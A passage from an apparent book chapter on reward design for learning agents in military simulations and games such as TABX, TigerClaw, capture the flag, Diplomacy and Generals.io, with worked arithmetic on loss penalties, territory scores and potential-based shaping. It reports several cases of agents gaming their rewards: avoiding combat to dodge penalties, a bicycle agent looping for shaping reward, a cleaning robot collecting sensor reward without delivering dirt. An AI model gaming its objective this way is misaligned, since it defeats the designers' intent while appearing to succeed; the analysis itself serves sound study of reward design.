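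They responded by adding a rule for games that reach the step limit before either team has destroyed the other. The team with the higher average health share wins, and the learning team loses if the shares are equal. Two armies that never meet finish with equal shares, so the learning team now loses if it hides for the whole game.

A worked example shows how much this rule can change. Suppose that a battle always leaves the winner with an average of 40% of its health and the loser with none. Winning is then worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and losing is worth −1.4. If a game without combat scored zero, an agent should fight only when its chance of winning was above 50%. Under TABX's rule, avoiding combat scores −1. With a chance p of winning, fighting is better when

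1.4p − 1.4(1 − p) > −1,

which holds for any p above about 14%.

Discounting weakens the remedy because an agent can reduce the penalty for a defeat by delaying it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its full value. An agent that expects to lose a battle soon may still prefer to run from it until time expires.

TABX's tie rule also reflects a judgement about the purpose of the fighting, since it always puts the burden of attacking on the learning team. A peacekeeping force that prevents a battle has succeeded, but it would lose under this rule. Lee and colleagues do not intend TABX as a model of real combat and discourage readers from treating its results as evidence about military capability. Their observation is useful here as evidence about how learning agents respond to a loss penalty.

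In two of the simulator's other scenarios, a stationary enemy damages any unit that comes within range, and agents receive negative rewards until they land a hit. Lee and colleagues added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one scenario, agents with this bonus began to win a meaningful share of games after about 15 million steps. In the other, the bonus sped up early progress but gave erratic results, and agents that acted more randomly during training reached similar win rates after about 20 million steps. An agent that avoids combat may therefore need more varied training as well as a smaller penalty.

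Rewarding agents based on shares of health introduces a different distortion. In TABX, an archer's shot does 28 points of damage, which kills a healer with 25 points of health but removes only about 4% of the health of a mammoth with 685. Since every unit has equal weight in the average, shooting the healer earns about 24 times as much reward as shooting the mammoth. Killing the healer first may well be good tactics, but the reward would be the same if the healer were far from the battle and had nobody to heal.

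An air-combat score by Yao and colleagues, which Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, describes in a survey of earlier work, shows how avoidance can creep in without an explicit penalty for losses. The score is

0.7 × outcome + 0.2 × share of time spent safe + 0.1 × share of missiles that hit.

The outcome is 1 for a win, one-third for a draw and 0 for a loss. "Safe" means that no enemy radar or missile is tracking the aircraft. If a pilot stays safe throughout, fires nothing and draws, the score is about 0.43, counting the missile term as zero. Suppose a pilot who fights is safe half the time, and that half the missiles hit in a win and none in a loss. A win then scores 0.85 and a loss 0.10. To maximize this score, a pilot should avoid any fight with less than about a 44% chance of success, even though nobody set that threshold explicitly.

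### Rewarding a good shot that misses

Losses depend partly on luck, since a missile fired from an excellent position can still miss. An agent that learns from the results alone may therefore abandon a good tactic after an unlucky miss or adopt a poor one after a lucky hit.

Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, tried to remove this luck from the reward. The team, from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory and its partner universities, worked on computer-controlled aircraft for pilot training. In their simulation, two learning aircraft fought one scripted opponent. Each learner built a script from a library of if-then rules, such as "if an enemy is within 80 kilometres, fire". After each encounter, the reward raised or lowered the weights of the rules in the script, making them more or less likely to be selected next time.

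The researchers compared three reward functions. The win-or-lose reward pays 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

The time-and-missile reward also grades how the team won or lost. Toubman's dissertation gives the formulas. Let m be the number of missiles the team fired, M the number it started with, t the length of the encounter and T the time limit. A win pays

3/4 + 1/8 × (1 − m/(M − 1)) + 1/8 × (1 − t/T),

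with the missile term never falling below zero. A loss pays

1/8 × m/M + 1/8 × t/T.

A team gets the highest reward for winning quickly with few missiles. A losing team gets a higher reward if it survives longer and fires more missiles, on the reasoning that it has at least created chances to win.

The kill-probability reward pays for the quality of each shot. When a missile reaches its target, the simulator calculates the probability P that it would destroy the aircraft, pays the shooter's team accordingly, and lets the fight continue as if the missile had failed. Later missiles share what is left of a total reward of 1:

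reward for missile n = Pₙ × (1 − rewards already assigned to both sides).

If a team's first missile has a 10% chance of killing the target and its second has an 80% chance, the team earns a reward of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, the probability that at least one of the two would have destroyed the target. If enemy missiles arrive between the two, the second missile earns less because the fight might already have ended. Each team's reward is therefore the probability that one of its own missiles would have ended the fight. In effect, the kill-probability reward replaces the result of one encounter with the average result of many encounters with the same shots.

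In the 2015 experiment, agents trained on kill probability performed between 10% and 19.4% better than agents trained on the other rewards, depending on the enemy's tactics. Toubman's dissertation repeated the comparison with the colours of the two sides exchanged and a different missile model. In the earlier model, the chance of a kill fell steadily with distance and reached zero at 80 kilometres. In the later one, a missile was certain to kill up to 50 kilometres, and most of the decline came between 63 and 71 kilometres. Toubman ran 150 training runs for each combination of reward and scenario, with 100 or 150 encounters in each run. The final win rates were:

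| Scenario | Win or lose | Time and missiles | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evasive enemy | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed tactics | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

Agents trained with the kill-probability reward had the highest win rate in every scenario. Their average lead of 8 percentage points over agents trained with the win-or-lose reward was statistically significant. The kill-probability reward helped most against an enemy that tried to evade missiles. Agents did not learn noticeably faster with it than with the win-or-lose reward, and the win rates diverged only after 40 to 80 encounters.

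The time-and-missile reward contained more expert knowledge than the win-or-lose reward, yet its average win rate was slightly lower, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Toubman blames the terms for time and missiles. The rule for updating the scripts suggests a more specific explanation. For a reward r, the weights change by

(r − 0.5) × 100, but never by less than −25.

Under the time-and-missile reward, a losing team could earn at most 0.25, which changed the weights by −25 points. Worse defeats also gave −25 because of the lower limit, so grading defeats had no effect on learning. A win changed the weights by 25 to 50 points, compared with 50 under the win-or-lose reward, so the extra terms could only reduce the change after a win.

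The same lower limit makes it harder to explain why the kill-probability reward succeeded. Suppose a script wins 40% of its encounters. Under the win-or-lose reward, its weights rise by 50 after each win and fall by 25 after each loss, for an average gain of 5. If the kill-probability reward is 0.4 every time, the weights fall by 10. The agent therefore reinforces a mediocre script under the win-or-lose reward but discards it under the kill-probability reward. Some of the improvement may have come from this higher standard, in addition to the removal of luck. Repeating the experiment with equal limits on gains and losses would separate the two effects.

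Even the win rate is a proxy in these experiments, because the aircraft are meant to serve as opponents for human pilots in training. Toubman notes that the most desirable behaviour for such an opponent may be whatever has the most training value. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards encourage optimal rather than realistic behaviour, because optimal behaviour is easier to measure. An opponent that wins 79% of its fights might be ideal for an experienced pilot but useless for a beginner. The kill-probability reward removes much of the luck from the score but still does not measure training value.

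### Decoys, jammers and acceptable risk

Missions against air defences show why a measure of losses must do more than count the units removed. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained agents on very simplified versions of such missions. The aircraft faced surface-to-air missiles, and some aircraft could jam the enemy's radar or act as decoys. The agents ran in a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator. They learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft exploiting the effects of the jammers and decoys on the missile site.

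A simple exchange ratio would be a poor objective for missions that suppress air defenses. A jammer may destroy nothing, so a reward for each aircraft's own kills would not reward it for helping. A decoy may do its job by being shot down, so a heavy loss penalty that valued decoys the same as crewed bombers would teach the agent to keep its decoys at home. A missile crew that switches off its radar out of fear may let a whole strike pass unharmed, but the ratio would not count this as a success because neither side has lost anything.

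Zhang and colleagues warn that reward functions can "drastically change AI behavior in often unexpected ways", and recommend that designers capture risk and intent accurately. In a loss-based reward, designers can express risk through the weights on different kinds of aircraft and crew, but intent is harder to include. If the purpose is to open a corridor for an hour, the missile site's condition after that hour hardly matters, and a function that still rewards destroying it could lead the agent to send aircraft back into danger needlessly.

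Records of past missions are little help in setting the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded. The records therefore contain little information about which choices lead to heavy losses. Simulations can produce any number of failures, but their estimates of risk depend on how accurately they model the enemy's missiles.

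This 2020 study is now mainly of historical interest as a demonstration of learning methods. Its agents were prone to sudden collapses in performance during training, and Zhang and colleagues saw promise in proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much a policy can change in one update. Stable training makes an agent more reliable at increasing its reward, so mistakes in the reward matter more.

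A later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), compared AI planning with operations research on the narrower task of planning a route through enemy airspace. Operations research is a family of mathematical methods for finding the best solution to a well-defined problem. The AI usually produced worse plans, but it could respond quickly to changes such as an unexpected missile site along the route, whereas the mathematical solution applied only to the original situation.

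Scholl and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to reroute uncrewed aircraft, with human operators reviewing the plans. They also want AI specialists to learn mission planning in depth, because people who do not know the field may fail to recognise undesirable behaviour and therefore be unable to write a suitable reward. An aircraft that turns back at the first sign of danger will usually survive, so loss figures alone would not show that it had failed its mission. Operations research has the same difficulty, since someone must still state how much risk is acceptable for a given chance of success.

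### Body counts in Vietnam

People respond to casualty measures too, and the US Army's use of body counts in Vietnam is the best-known example. The war had few front lines whose movement could show progress, so officers reported how many enemies their units had killed. During Operation Speedy Express in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, which led critics to conclude that many of the dead were civilians. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2% considered the body count a valid measure of progress, and most said that units often inflated it. Historians disagree about how much the measure shaped the war. Nick Turse argues in *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013) that pressure for high counts helped drive the widespread killing of civilians. Gregory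 Daddis gives the body count a smaller role in *No Sure Victory* (2011), because the Army collected many other statistics, including figures on roads, villages and enemy attacks. He argues that commanders never worked out which of these numbers showed progress towards their political goals, so replacing the body count with another statistic would not have solved the problem.

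## Territory and control points as objectives

Territory is the usual alternative to casualties as a measure of success, and it is sometimes the reason for the war, as in Clausewitz's example of a conquered province. It is also easy to program as an objective, since the simulator already tracks every unit's position. But the designer has to decide what counts as taking territory, and that choice can change which plan looks best.

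### Four ways to count ground

A territory reward can be based on crossing a line, holding a place when the game ends, the number of turns spent holding it, or the number of regions held. These rewards can favor very different strategies. Suppose blue has ten turns to fight over a town on the far bank of a river, with thinly populated farmland around it. Blue can rush the town on the last turn, seize it early and lose it at the end, or go around it and occupy the farmland.

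| Plan | Units across the river | Holds town at the end | Turns holding town | Districts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rush | 6 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Early seizure | 3 | No | 7 | 0 |
| Farmland sweep | 4 | No | 0 | 5 |

The late rush scores best if the reward depends on the number of crossings or on who holds the town at the end. The early seizure scores best if the reward counts turns spent holding the town, and the farmland sweep scores best if it counts districts.

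A reward for crossing a river suits a force whose job is to open a route. The agent receives the full reward once a unit is across, even if the enemy surrounds that unit a minute later. Scoring who holds the town at the end avoids this problem, but it gives a town that burned down in the fighting the same score as one that surrendered intact. Rewarding each turn of control, as Atlatl does for its cities, gives an agent a reason to arrive early and stay. It can also credit an early seizure with seven turns of occupation, which are worthless if blue only wanted the town as a bargaining chip on turn ten. Counting the regions held steers the agent towards whichever are easiest to take. Some strategic games use a single balance of territory between two states, as Kenneth Payne does in simulated nuclear crises between language models.

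None of these measures includes the troops and supplies needed to hold the ground. In Atlatl, for example, a side can hold a city without keeping any units there. A real occupier needs a garrison, and its size depends heavily on how many people live there and whether they resist. The garrison also needs food and fuel, which get harder to deliver as the army advances. The measures also leave out whether the opponent has accepted the loss. The number of hexagons lost is the same whether the defeated state signs a treaty or raises a new army, but only the treaty offers much prospect of keeping the province without another war.

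### TigerClaw and the dry river bed

In TigerClaw, the US Army Research Laboratory's StarCraft II scenario, Blue's armoured task force must cross a wadi, a dry river bed with two usable crossing points, and defeat the Red force on the other side so that a larger Blue force can pass through. Goecks and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for crossing the wadi or destroying a Red unit, and deducted 10 for retreating or losing a Blue unit. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, a study of how tampered battlefield data affects these agents, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) specify that each unit earns the crossing reward separately.

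The penalty for retreating stops an agent from collecting points by driving back and forth. Because the rewards are equal in size, a unit that crosses and dies without hitting anything earns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a unit that never moves. Discounting makes the failed attack slightly better than staying put, because the penalty for dying comes after the reward for crossing. Goecks and colleagues note with concern that learned policies will sacrifice units for a higher final reward, which a human commander might find unacceptable. They add that a penalty for losses is hard to balance against other goals.

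Blue's mission is to cross the wadi, neutralise Red and control certain locations. The listed reward terms cover the crossing and the fighting, but none of them rewards holding those locations.

Goecks and colleagues tested the trained agent in 100 battles against a scripted opponent and compared it with a human who played 10. The agent earned a slightly higher average reward and lost fewer units. One person playing ten battles is a weak baseline, and the total reward does not separate points for territory from points for kills.

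Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) used the same reward in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* and reported the casualties. They trained one agent by starting it near the end of a battle that a human had already played, then moving the start earlier as the agent improved. Another agent always started at the beginning of the battle. The last column below shows the combat part of the reward, which is 10 times the difference in losses.

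| Player | Blue losses | Red losses | Combat points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Agent guided by the demonstration | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Agent without guidance | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |

Waytowich and colleagues conclude that the guided agent matched the human. It did on Blue losses, but the human destroyed almost four more Red units. The unguided agent was trained on the same reward as the guided one but lost more than four times as many units, so its poor result reflects a failure to learn rather than a different objective.

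Waytowich and colleagues do not report how much ground each player held, but they do report distances travelled. The guided agent's tanks drove nearly four times as far as the human's, which they acknowledge may have used more fuel. The reward did not account for fuel, so the agent was not trained to save it. A real armoured force that drove four times as far might not have enough fuel left to hold the far bank.

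The comparison with military doctrine comes from a separate experiment. Goecks and colleagues rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator, and trained an agent there with a different reward:

- plus 1 for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one
- minus 1 for losing a unit and 0.5 for having one damaged
- minus 0.01 at every step for each kilometre from the goal.

The baseline was a set of rules that military experts wrote from doctrine. Over 100 runs, the learned commander reduced Blue's average losses from about 4 to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with its tank and mechanised infantry companies and keeping weaker units out of contact.

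That is a large improvement in casualties, but only the agent had trained on a reward for casualties. Goecks and colleagues do not compare how close the two commanders came to the goal. The distance penalty also discourages a commander from waiting for darkness or artillery. A unit 10 kilometres from the goal loses 0.1 points per step, so waiting ten steps reduces the reward as much as losing the unit.

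### Removing the reward for ground

Dabholkar and colleagues also trained agents on a second map, NTC, named after the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin. Blue starts near the fort, and Red advances from around Bicycle Lake. Kills and losses earn the same points as in TigerClaw, but there is no reward for terrain. The researchers intended this to encourage Blue to defend and focus on destroying Red units.

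Red's behaviour and the terrain also differ between the two maps. In TigerClaw, Red is scripted to defend its positions, while on the NTC map it is scripted to seek out and destroy Blue. A Blue force that only shot at whatever came near would look defensive on the NTC map under either reward, because Red comes to it. Comparing the two maps therefore cannot show how much of any change in Blue's behaviour comes from the reward.

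A cleaner experiment would train four agents on one map, with and without the crossing reward, against a Red force that attacks and one that defends. If Blue advances only because of the crossing reward, it should stay put without that reward, even when Red also stays put. But Blue might still advance, because the remaining reward is the plain difference in losses, which favours any fight Blue can win on those terms, wherever it happens. A Blue force that expected to destroy two Red units for each one it lost would gain by going to find them.

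The NTC reward also gives no points for protecting Fort Irwin. Blue earns the same points for destroying Red's column in front of the fort as for letting Red drive in and ambushing it on the way out. A designer who wants to teach an agent to defend a place has to give that place some value in the reward.

### Capturing the flag or destroying the other team

In capture the flag, a player must reach a point on the enemy's side and return home. *From Rules to Reasoning*, a paper by Straford, Reliford and Milligan presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, uses a version they built with three drones on each side. The drones move one cell at a time on a grid of 20 by 15 cells with randomly placed obstacles. Each drone starts with 100 health points and loses 25 with each hit. A team wins at once if it brings the enemy's flag home or destroys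 all three enemy drones. If neither happens within 200 turns, the team with the higher cumulative score wins.

Agents receive 5 points for each point of damage and 50 for each kill. Destroying one drone is worth 5 × 100 + 50 = 550 points, and destroying the whole team 1,650. Agents also receive rewards for capturing the flag, returning it and surviving each turn, and lose 100 points for hitting a teammate. Straford and colleagues say that this structure promotes completing the mission, surviving and coordinating "rather than purely aggressive elimination". That claim depends on the size of the flag rewards, which they do not state.

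Let F be the total reward for capturing the flag and bringing it home. Leaving aside survival rewards, discounting and the risk of losing drones, a team could earn:

| Plan | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Take the flag without fighting | F |
| Destroy all three drones | 1,650 |
| Destroy two, hit the third three times, then take the flag | 1,475 + F |

Going straight for the flag earns more reward than destroying the enemy only if F is above 1,650. The mixed plan earns more than destroying the enemy if F is above 175, and more than going straight for the flag for any F. In this simplified version, the highest-reward plan therefore always includes destroying at least two drones. The claim could still be literally true, because a plan that ends with the flag is not *purely* elimination. A very large F would also matter once risk is included, because an agent that might lose its drones in a fight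 would risk a larger reward by delaying the capture.

The rules of the game also favour fighting. Once in range, three drones that hit with every shot can destroy the other team in four turns of firing. A flag run takes at least 24 moves, even from the best starting position, and destroying the carrier sends the flag back to its base. If the score at turn 200 counts the same points as the reward, a team can also win on damage alone.

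The survival reward discourages teams from ending the game by either route. If a team could take the flag on turn 24 but waits until turn 200, three surviving drones collect another 3 × 176 = 528 survival rewards. At one point each, these would together be worth almost as much as a kill.

Straford and colleagues report that their best agents captured the flag more often and survived better than scripted ones, but they give no figures. The number of games that ended by flag capture, by elimination and by running out of time would show which incentive influenced the agents most. Publishing F would let readers check whether the agents did what the reward encouraged.

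### Supply centres in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, raises the same issue for whole countries. Seven powers compete for Europe at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and a power wins outright by controlling 18. A power also needs one centre for each army or fleet it keeps, so its military strength depends directly on territory. The game uses no dice, and players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A power can rarely advance far without another's help.

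Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected more than 150,000 games of Diplomacy between humans, and about 60% were draws. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* explains that under Calhamer's rules a game has either one winner or an agreed tie among the survivors. The rules therefore give players no reason to prefer a draw with 14 supply centres to a draw with 2. Tournament organisers and researchers have added their own scoring systems, which differ in what a country should aim for when it can't win.

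Draw-size scoring divides one point equally among the survivors. Proportional scoring gives each power its share of the centres. Sum-of-squares scoring gives power i

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where C is a power's number of centres. The table shows the scores for four possible draws.

| Final centres | Draw-size | Proportional | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 10, 10 | 0.333 each | 0.412, 0.294, 0.294 | 0.495, 0.253, 0.253 |
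| 13, 11, 10 | 0.333 each | 0.382, 0.324, 0.294 | 0.433, 0.310, 0.256 |
| 16, 16, 2 | 0.333 each | 0.471, 0.471, 0.059 | 0.496, 0.496, 0.008 |
| 17, 17 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Under draw-size scoring, a power with 14 centres gains nothing by taking a fifteenth unless this helps it win outright or eliminate another power. If two 16-centre powers together eliminate a neighbour that has 2 centres, each gains 0.167 points, compared with only 0.004 under sum-of-squares scoring. Sum-of-squares scoring also gives the small neighbour almost no reason to hold on, because surviving with 2 centres earns it less than 0.01 points, compared with a third of a point under draw-size scoring.

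Sum-of-squares scoring also gives every power an interest in weakening the leader. If the leader drops from 14 centres to 13 and a rival gains the lost centre, the third power's score rises slightly without any action of its own. Under proportional scoring, its score would not change. Players discussed this difference in *Scoring systems*, a forum thread that teccles (2020) started by proposing the proportional rule. One argued that pulling back the leader keeps games balanced. Another objected that sum-of-squares rewards the largest power too much and discourages sacrifices that lead to a win. The same player argued that a power with 8 centres that has broken through the usual stalemate line is much better off than one with 9 that has not. A count of centres does not reflect this advantage because it does not include their locations.

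A small power can also matter more than its size implies. *Scoring Draws*, an essay by a player, describes a game in which Italy finished with six centres and Russia with two after both helped hold a defensive line against France. The essay argues that Italy had not done three times as well as Russia, because either could have let France through. Sum-of-squares scoring would give Italy nine times Russia's score. Counting territory is particularly misleading in a coalition where even the weakest member could change the result.

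Teccles suspects that most scoring systems, including sum-of-squares, came from the need to score tournament games that had to stop early. That reason is sensible for a tournament but has little to do with what a government would want from a war.

### What the Diplomacy agents trained on

Researchers have trained agents on different versions of these scores, mostly for "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. Paquette and colleagues first trained DipNet to imitate human players, then improved it through self-play. The self-play reward was the average of two parts. One gave 1 point for each centre gained and subtracted 1 for each centre lost. The other gave 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, divided 34 points in proportion to centres. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) lists DipNet among earlier work that used sum-of-squares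 scoring, but Paquette and colleagues describe a different training reward.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind agents that were trained with a reward of 1 for a win and their share of the centres for a draw. In evaluation, the researchers split draws equally among the survivors, so a power that finished with 14 centres against two rivals with 10 each would receive 0.412 in training but 0.333 in evaluation. They also used equal shares when they trained their first value estimates, which predict a player's final reward from the current position, on human games. The agents beat DipNet convincingly despite the mismatch, but their published scores do not measure exactly what they learned to maximise.

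A measure taken at the end of a game can reward an agent for grabbing centres that it would lose a year later. Agents could not plan for this in this training, because the software forced a draw with a probability of 5% each year after the second game year, so they could not know which year would be the last. Anthony and colleagues introduced the random ending because their agents could not agree to draws, and because it gave weak powers a reason to survive. By contrast, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models playing France in the version with messages, takes the game score at a fixed date, the end of 1925.

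In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained Facebook's SearchBot agent to imitate human moves and predict final sum-of-squares scores, then had it use those predictions to choose between moves. SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people online, most of them under draw-size scoring, and averaged 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player. When Gray and colleagues rescored all the games by sum-of-squares, its average rose to 30.9%. SearchBot was well above average under both systems, but the scoring rule alone changed its result by more than 4 percentage points.

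Sum-of-squares scoring then became common in this research. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) use it, as does the evaluation of *DipLLM* (2025), a language model fine-tuned for the game. *Richelieu* (2024), which describes another language-model agent, instead gives 93 points for a win, 37 to the largest power in a draw and 14 to the second largest. Scores from these papers are not directly comparable, even when agents play on the same map.

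There is some evidence that training made agents less cooperative. In Diplomacy, a unit can support another power's attack or defence. Paquette and colleagues found that such support made the difference between success and failure 10.2% of the time for the imitation agent, but only 5.3% of the time after self-play. Anthony and colleagues found that their trained agents intruded on their neighbours more often than the imitation agent did, and helped other powers to defend less often and to attack more often.

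A reward for centres could produce this behaviour, but neither experiment isolates its effect. Paquette and colleagues point instead to their learning method, which had already failed to discover cooperation in simpler games. Anthony and colleagues also trained an agent with that method but left out the reward for each centre gained, and its play became less peaceful too. That reward is therefore not necessary for the change, although the agent's reward in a draw still depended on its share of the centres. Training the same agent with a rule that rewards all survivors of a draw equally would show whether it plays more peacefully when extra centres do not increase that reward.

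## Reward terms added to guide learning

Rewarding an agent only for winning would spare the designer many of the choices about casualties and ground, but an untrained agent rarely wins. If only one sequence of ten moves led to a win, an agent choosing at random among the seven actions open to an Atlatl infantry unit would find it about once in 282 million attempts. Most games can be won in many ways, but after a game of several hundred moves, the learning algorithm still has to work out from a single number how much each move contributed.

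Designers add intermediate rewards to speed up or steer learning, a practice known as reward shaping. In air combat, Sun and Tan reward an agent for closing on an enemy aircraft, keeping it in a good tracking position and launching a missile, and penalize duplicate launches. An agent can earn most of these rewards long before it can win a fight.

Added reward terms can shorten training considerably. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, a guide to training agents for the military simulator JCATS, describes a navigation task in a simplified stand-in for the simulator's maze. An agent that could observe only its own position needed 2.5 million simulation steps, or 300,000 with an added "soft reward". Letting the agent see its surroundings reduced the number to 132,000, so a designer whose agent learns slowly should probably check what it can observe before adding rewards.

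An agent can also learn to pursue the extra rewards instead of the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm added a seemingly reasonable shaping reward when they tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the extra reward.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as the agent's share of the map. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

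F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back costs one.

Suppose a game passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, ending in s_T. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. What remains is

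γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −φ(s₀) is left. The starting position doesn't depend on how the agent plays, so the extra rewards change the expected return of every policy by the same amount:

J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[φ(s₀)].

Policies therefore keep the same ranking under the shaped reward as under the unshaped one. No change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, so the two can never be a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it.

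Potentials remove the incentive for loops like the bicycle's. Suppose a hill has a potential of 10 and the surrounding plain has a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. A unit that climbs the hill earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it comes straight back down, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore earns nothing. With a flat bonus of 10 for reaching the hill and no penalty for leaving, the unit could earn 10 points on every trip.

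### What the guarantee requires

A potential that keeps its value in the final state can give the agent a second objective. Suppose φ is the share of the map an agent holds. The leftover term γᵀφ(s_T) then rewards the agent for territory held at the end. Setting the final potential to zero removes this reward, although the reward for the last move can then look oddly small. If a win is worth 1 and the winner's potential just before the end is 0.8, the reward for that move is only 0.2, because the agent already received the rest earlier in the game.

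The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If a designer leaves out γ and uses φ(s′) − φ(s), the agent gains 10 for climbing the hill and loses 10 for coming down one step later, which is discounted to 9. The agent therefore gains a point by going up and back down. TigerClaw's reward of 10 for crossing the river bed and its penalty of 10 for retreating have this undiscounted form. A unit on the far bank also keeps its 10 points when the game ends, so the crossing reward is part of the agent's objective as well as a guide to learning.

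Finally, the potential must depend only on the state. A bonus for firing a missile depends on the action and is never subtracted later. Ng and colleagues proved that their form always preserves the optimal policy, and that it is the only form guaranteed to do so when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other addition could make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the particular game has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

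A potential-based term does not improve a bad objective. Osei's cleaning robot, which learned to earn its sensor's reward without delivering any dirt, was trained with one. The potential rose as the robot approached dirt and, once it was carrying some, as it approached the bin. Osei used the term because it could not introduce a new gap between the sensor's reward and the true one, but the existing gap was enough to produce the failure.

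The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. This is consistent with the algebra, since potential-based terms cancel and doubling them does not change the best policy, as doubling an ordinary bonus can. This lower sensitivity may be more useful than speed to a wargame designer who has to guess the weights.

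### When the opponent is learning too

The derivation treats everything outside the agent as fixed, including its opponent. In self-play, the opponent also changes, and training tends towards an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based terms don't change any player's best replies, so they preserve the equilibria, but they can change which one the players reach if a game has several. Wang and Soatto, in *MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford, cite Devlin and Kudenko (2011) for this finding and for the warning that shaping can help or hurt performance depending on the choice of potential.

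Consider an invented border crisis in which two states each decide whether to attack. The table gives one state's payoff.

| Its own choice | Other state holds back | Other state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by matching the other's choice to hold back or attack, so peace and war are both equilibria. A state that expects the other to hold back with probability p should hold back when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 50%.

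Suppose the crisis lasts several turns, and the designer adds a potential that rises as troops move towards the border. The agents gain reward for each advance and lose it later. Early in training, they don't yet expect the loss, so they advance more often than they otherwise would. If this brings the chance of restraint below 50%, attacking becomes the better choice for both, and further training reinforces it. The potential hasn't changed the best replies, but the agents have learned to fight a war that they might have learned to avoid under a different potential.

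In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result, so the choice of equilibrium matters less for the score. It can still affect the style of play, which the sponsor of a wargame often wants to study.

### Generals.io

The most favourable example comes from Generals.io, a browser game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for the two-player version. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard showing each side's total land and army. Bases and captured castles each produce one soldier per turn. Every owned cell produces one soldier every 25 turns, so 25 extra cells produce as many soldiers as a castle.

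Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers, and the castle then needs 40 to 50 turns to replace them. Until then, the player is more exposed to attack. An agent rewarded only at the end of the game has to learn through many wins and losses that capturing a castle is worth the risk.

Straka and Schmid gave 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and added a potential-based term with

φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles.

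Each component is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and is zero when the totals are equal. With the logarithm, doubling one's own army changes the score by the same amount as halving the enemy's. It also makes one player's potential the negative of the other's, so the shaped game still has no outcome that both players prefer to another.

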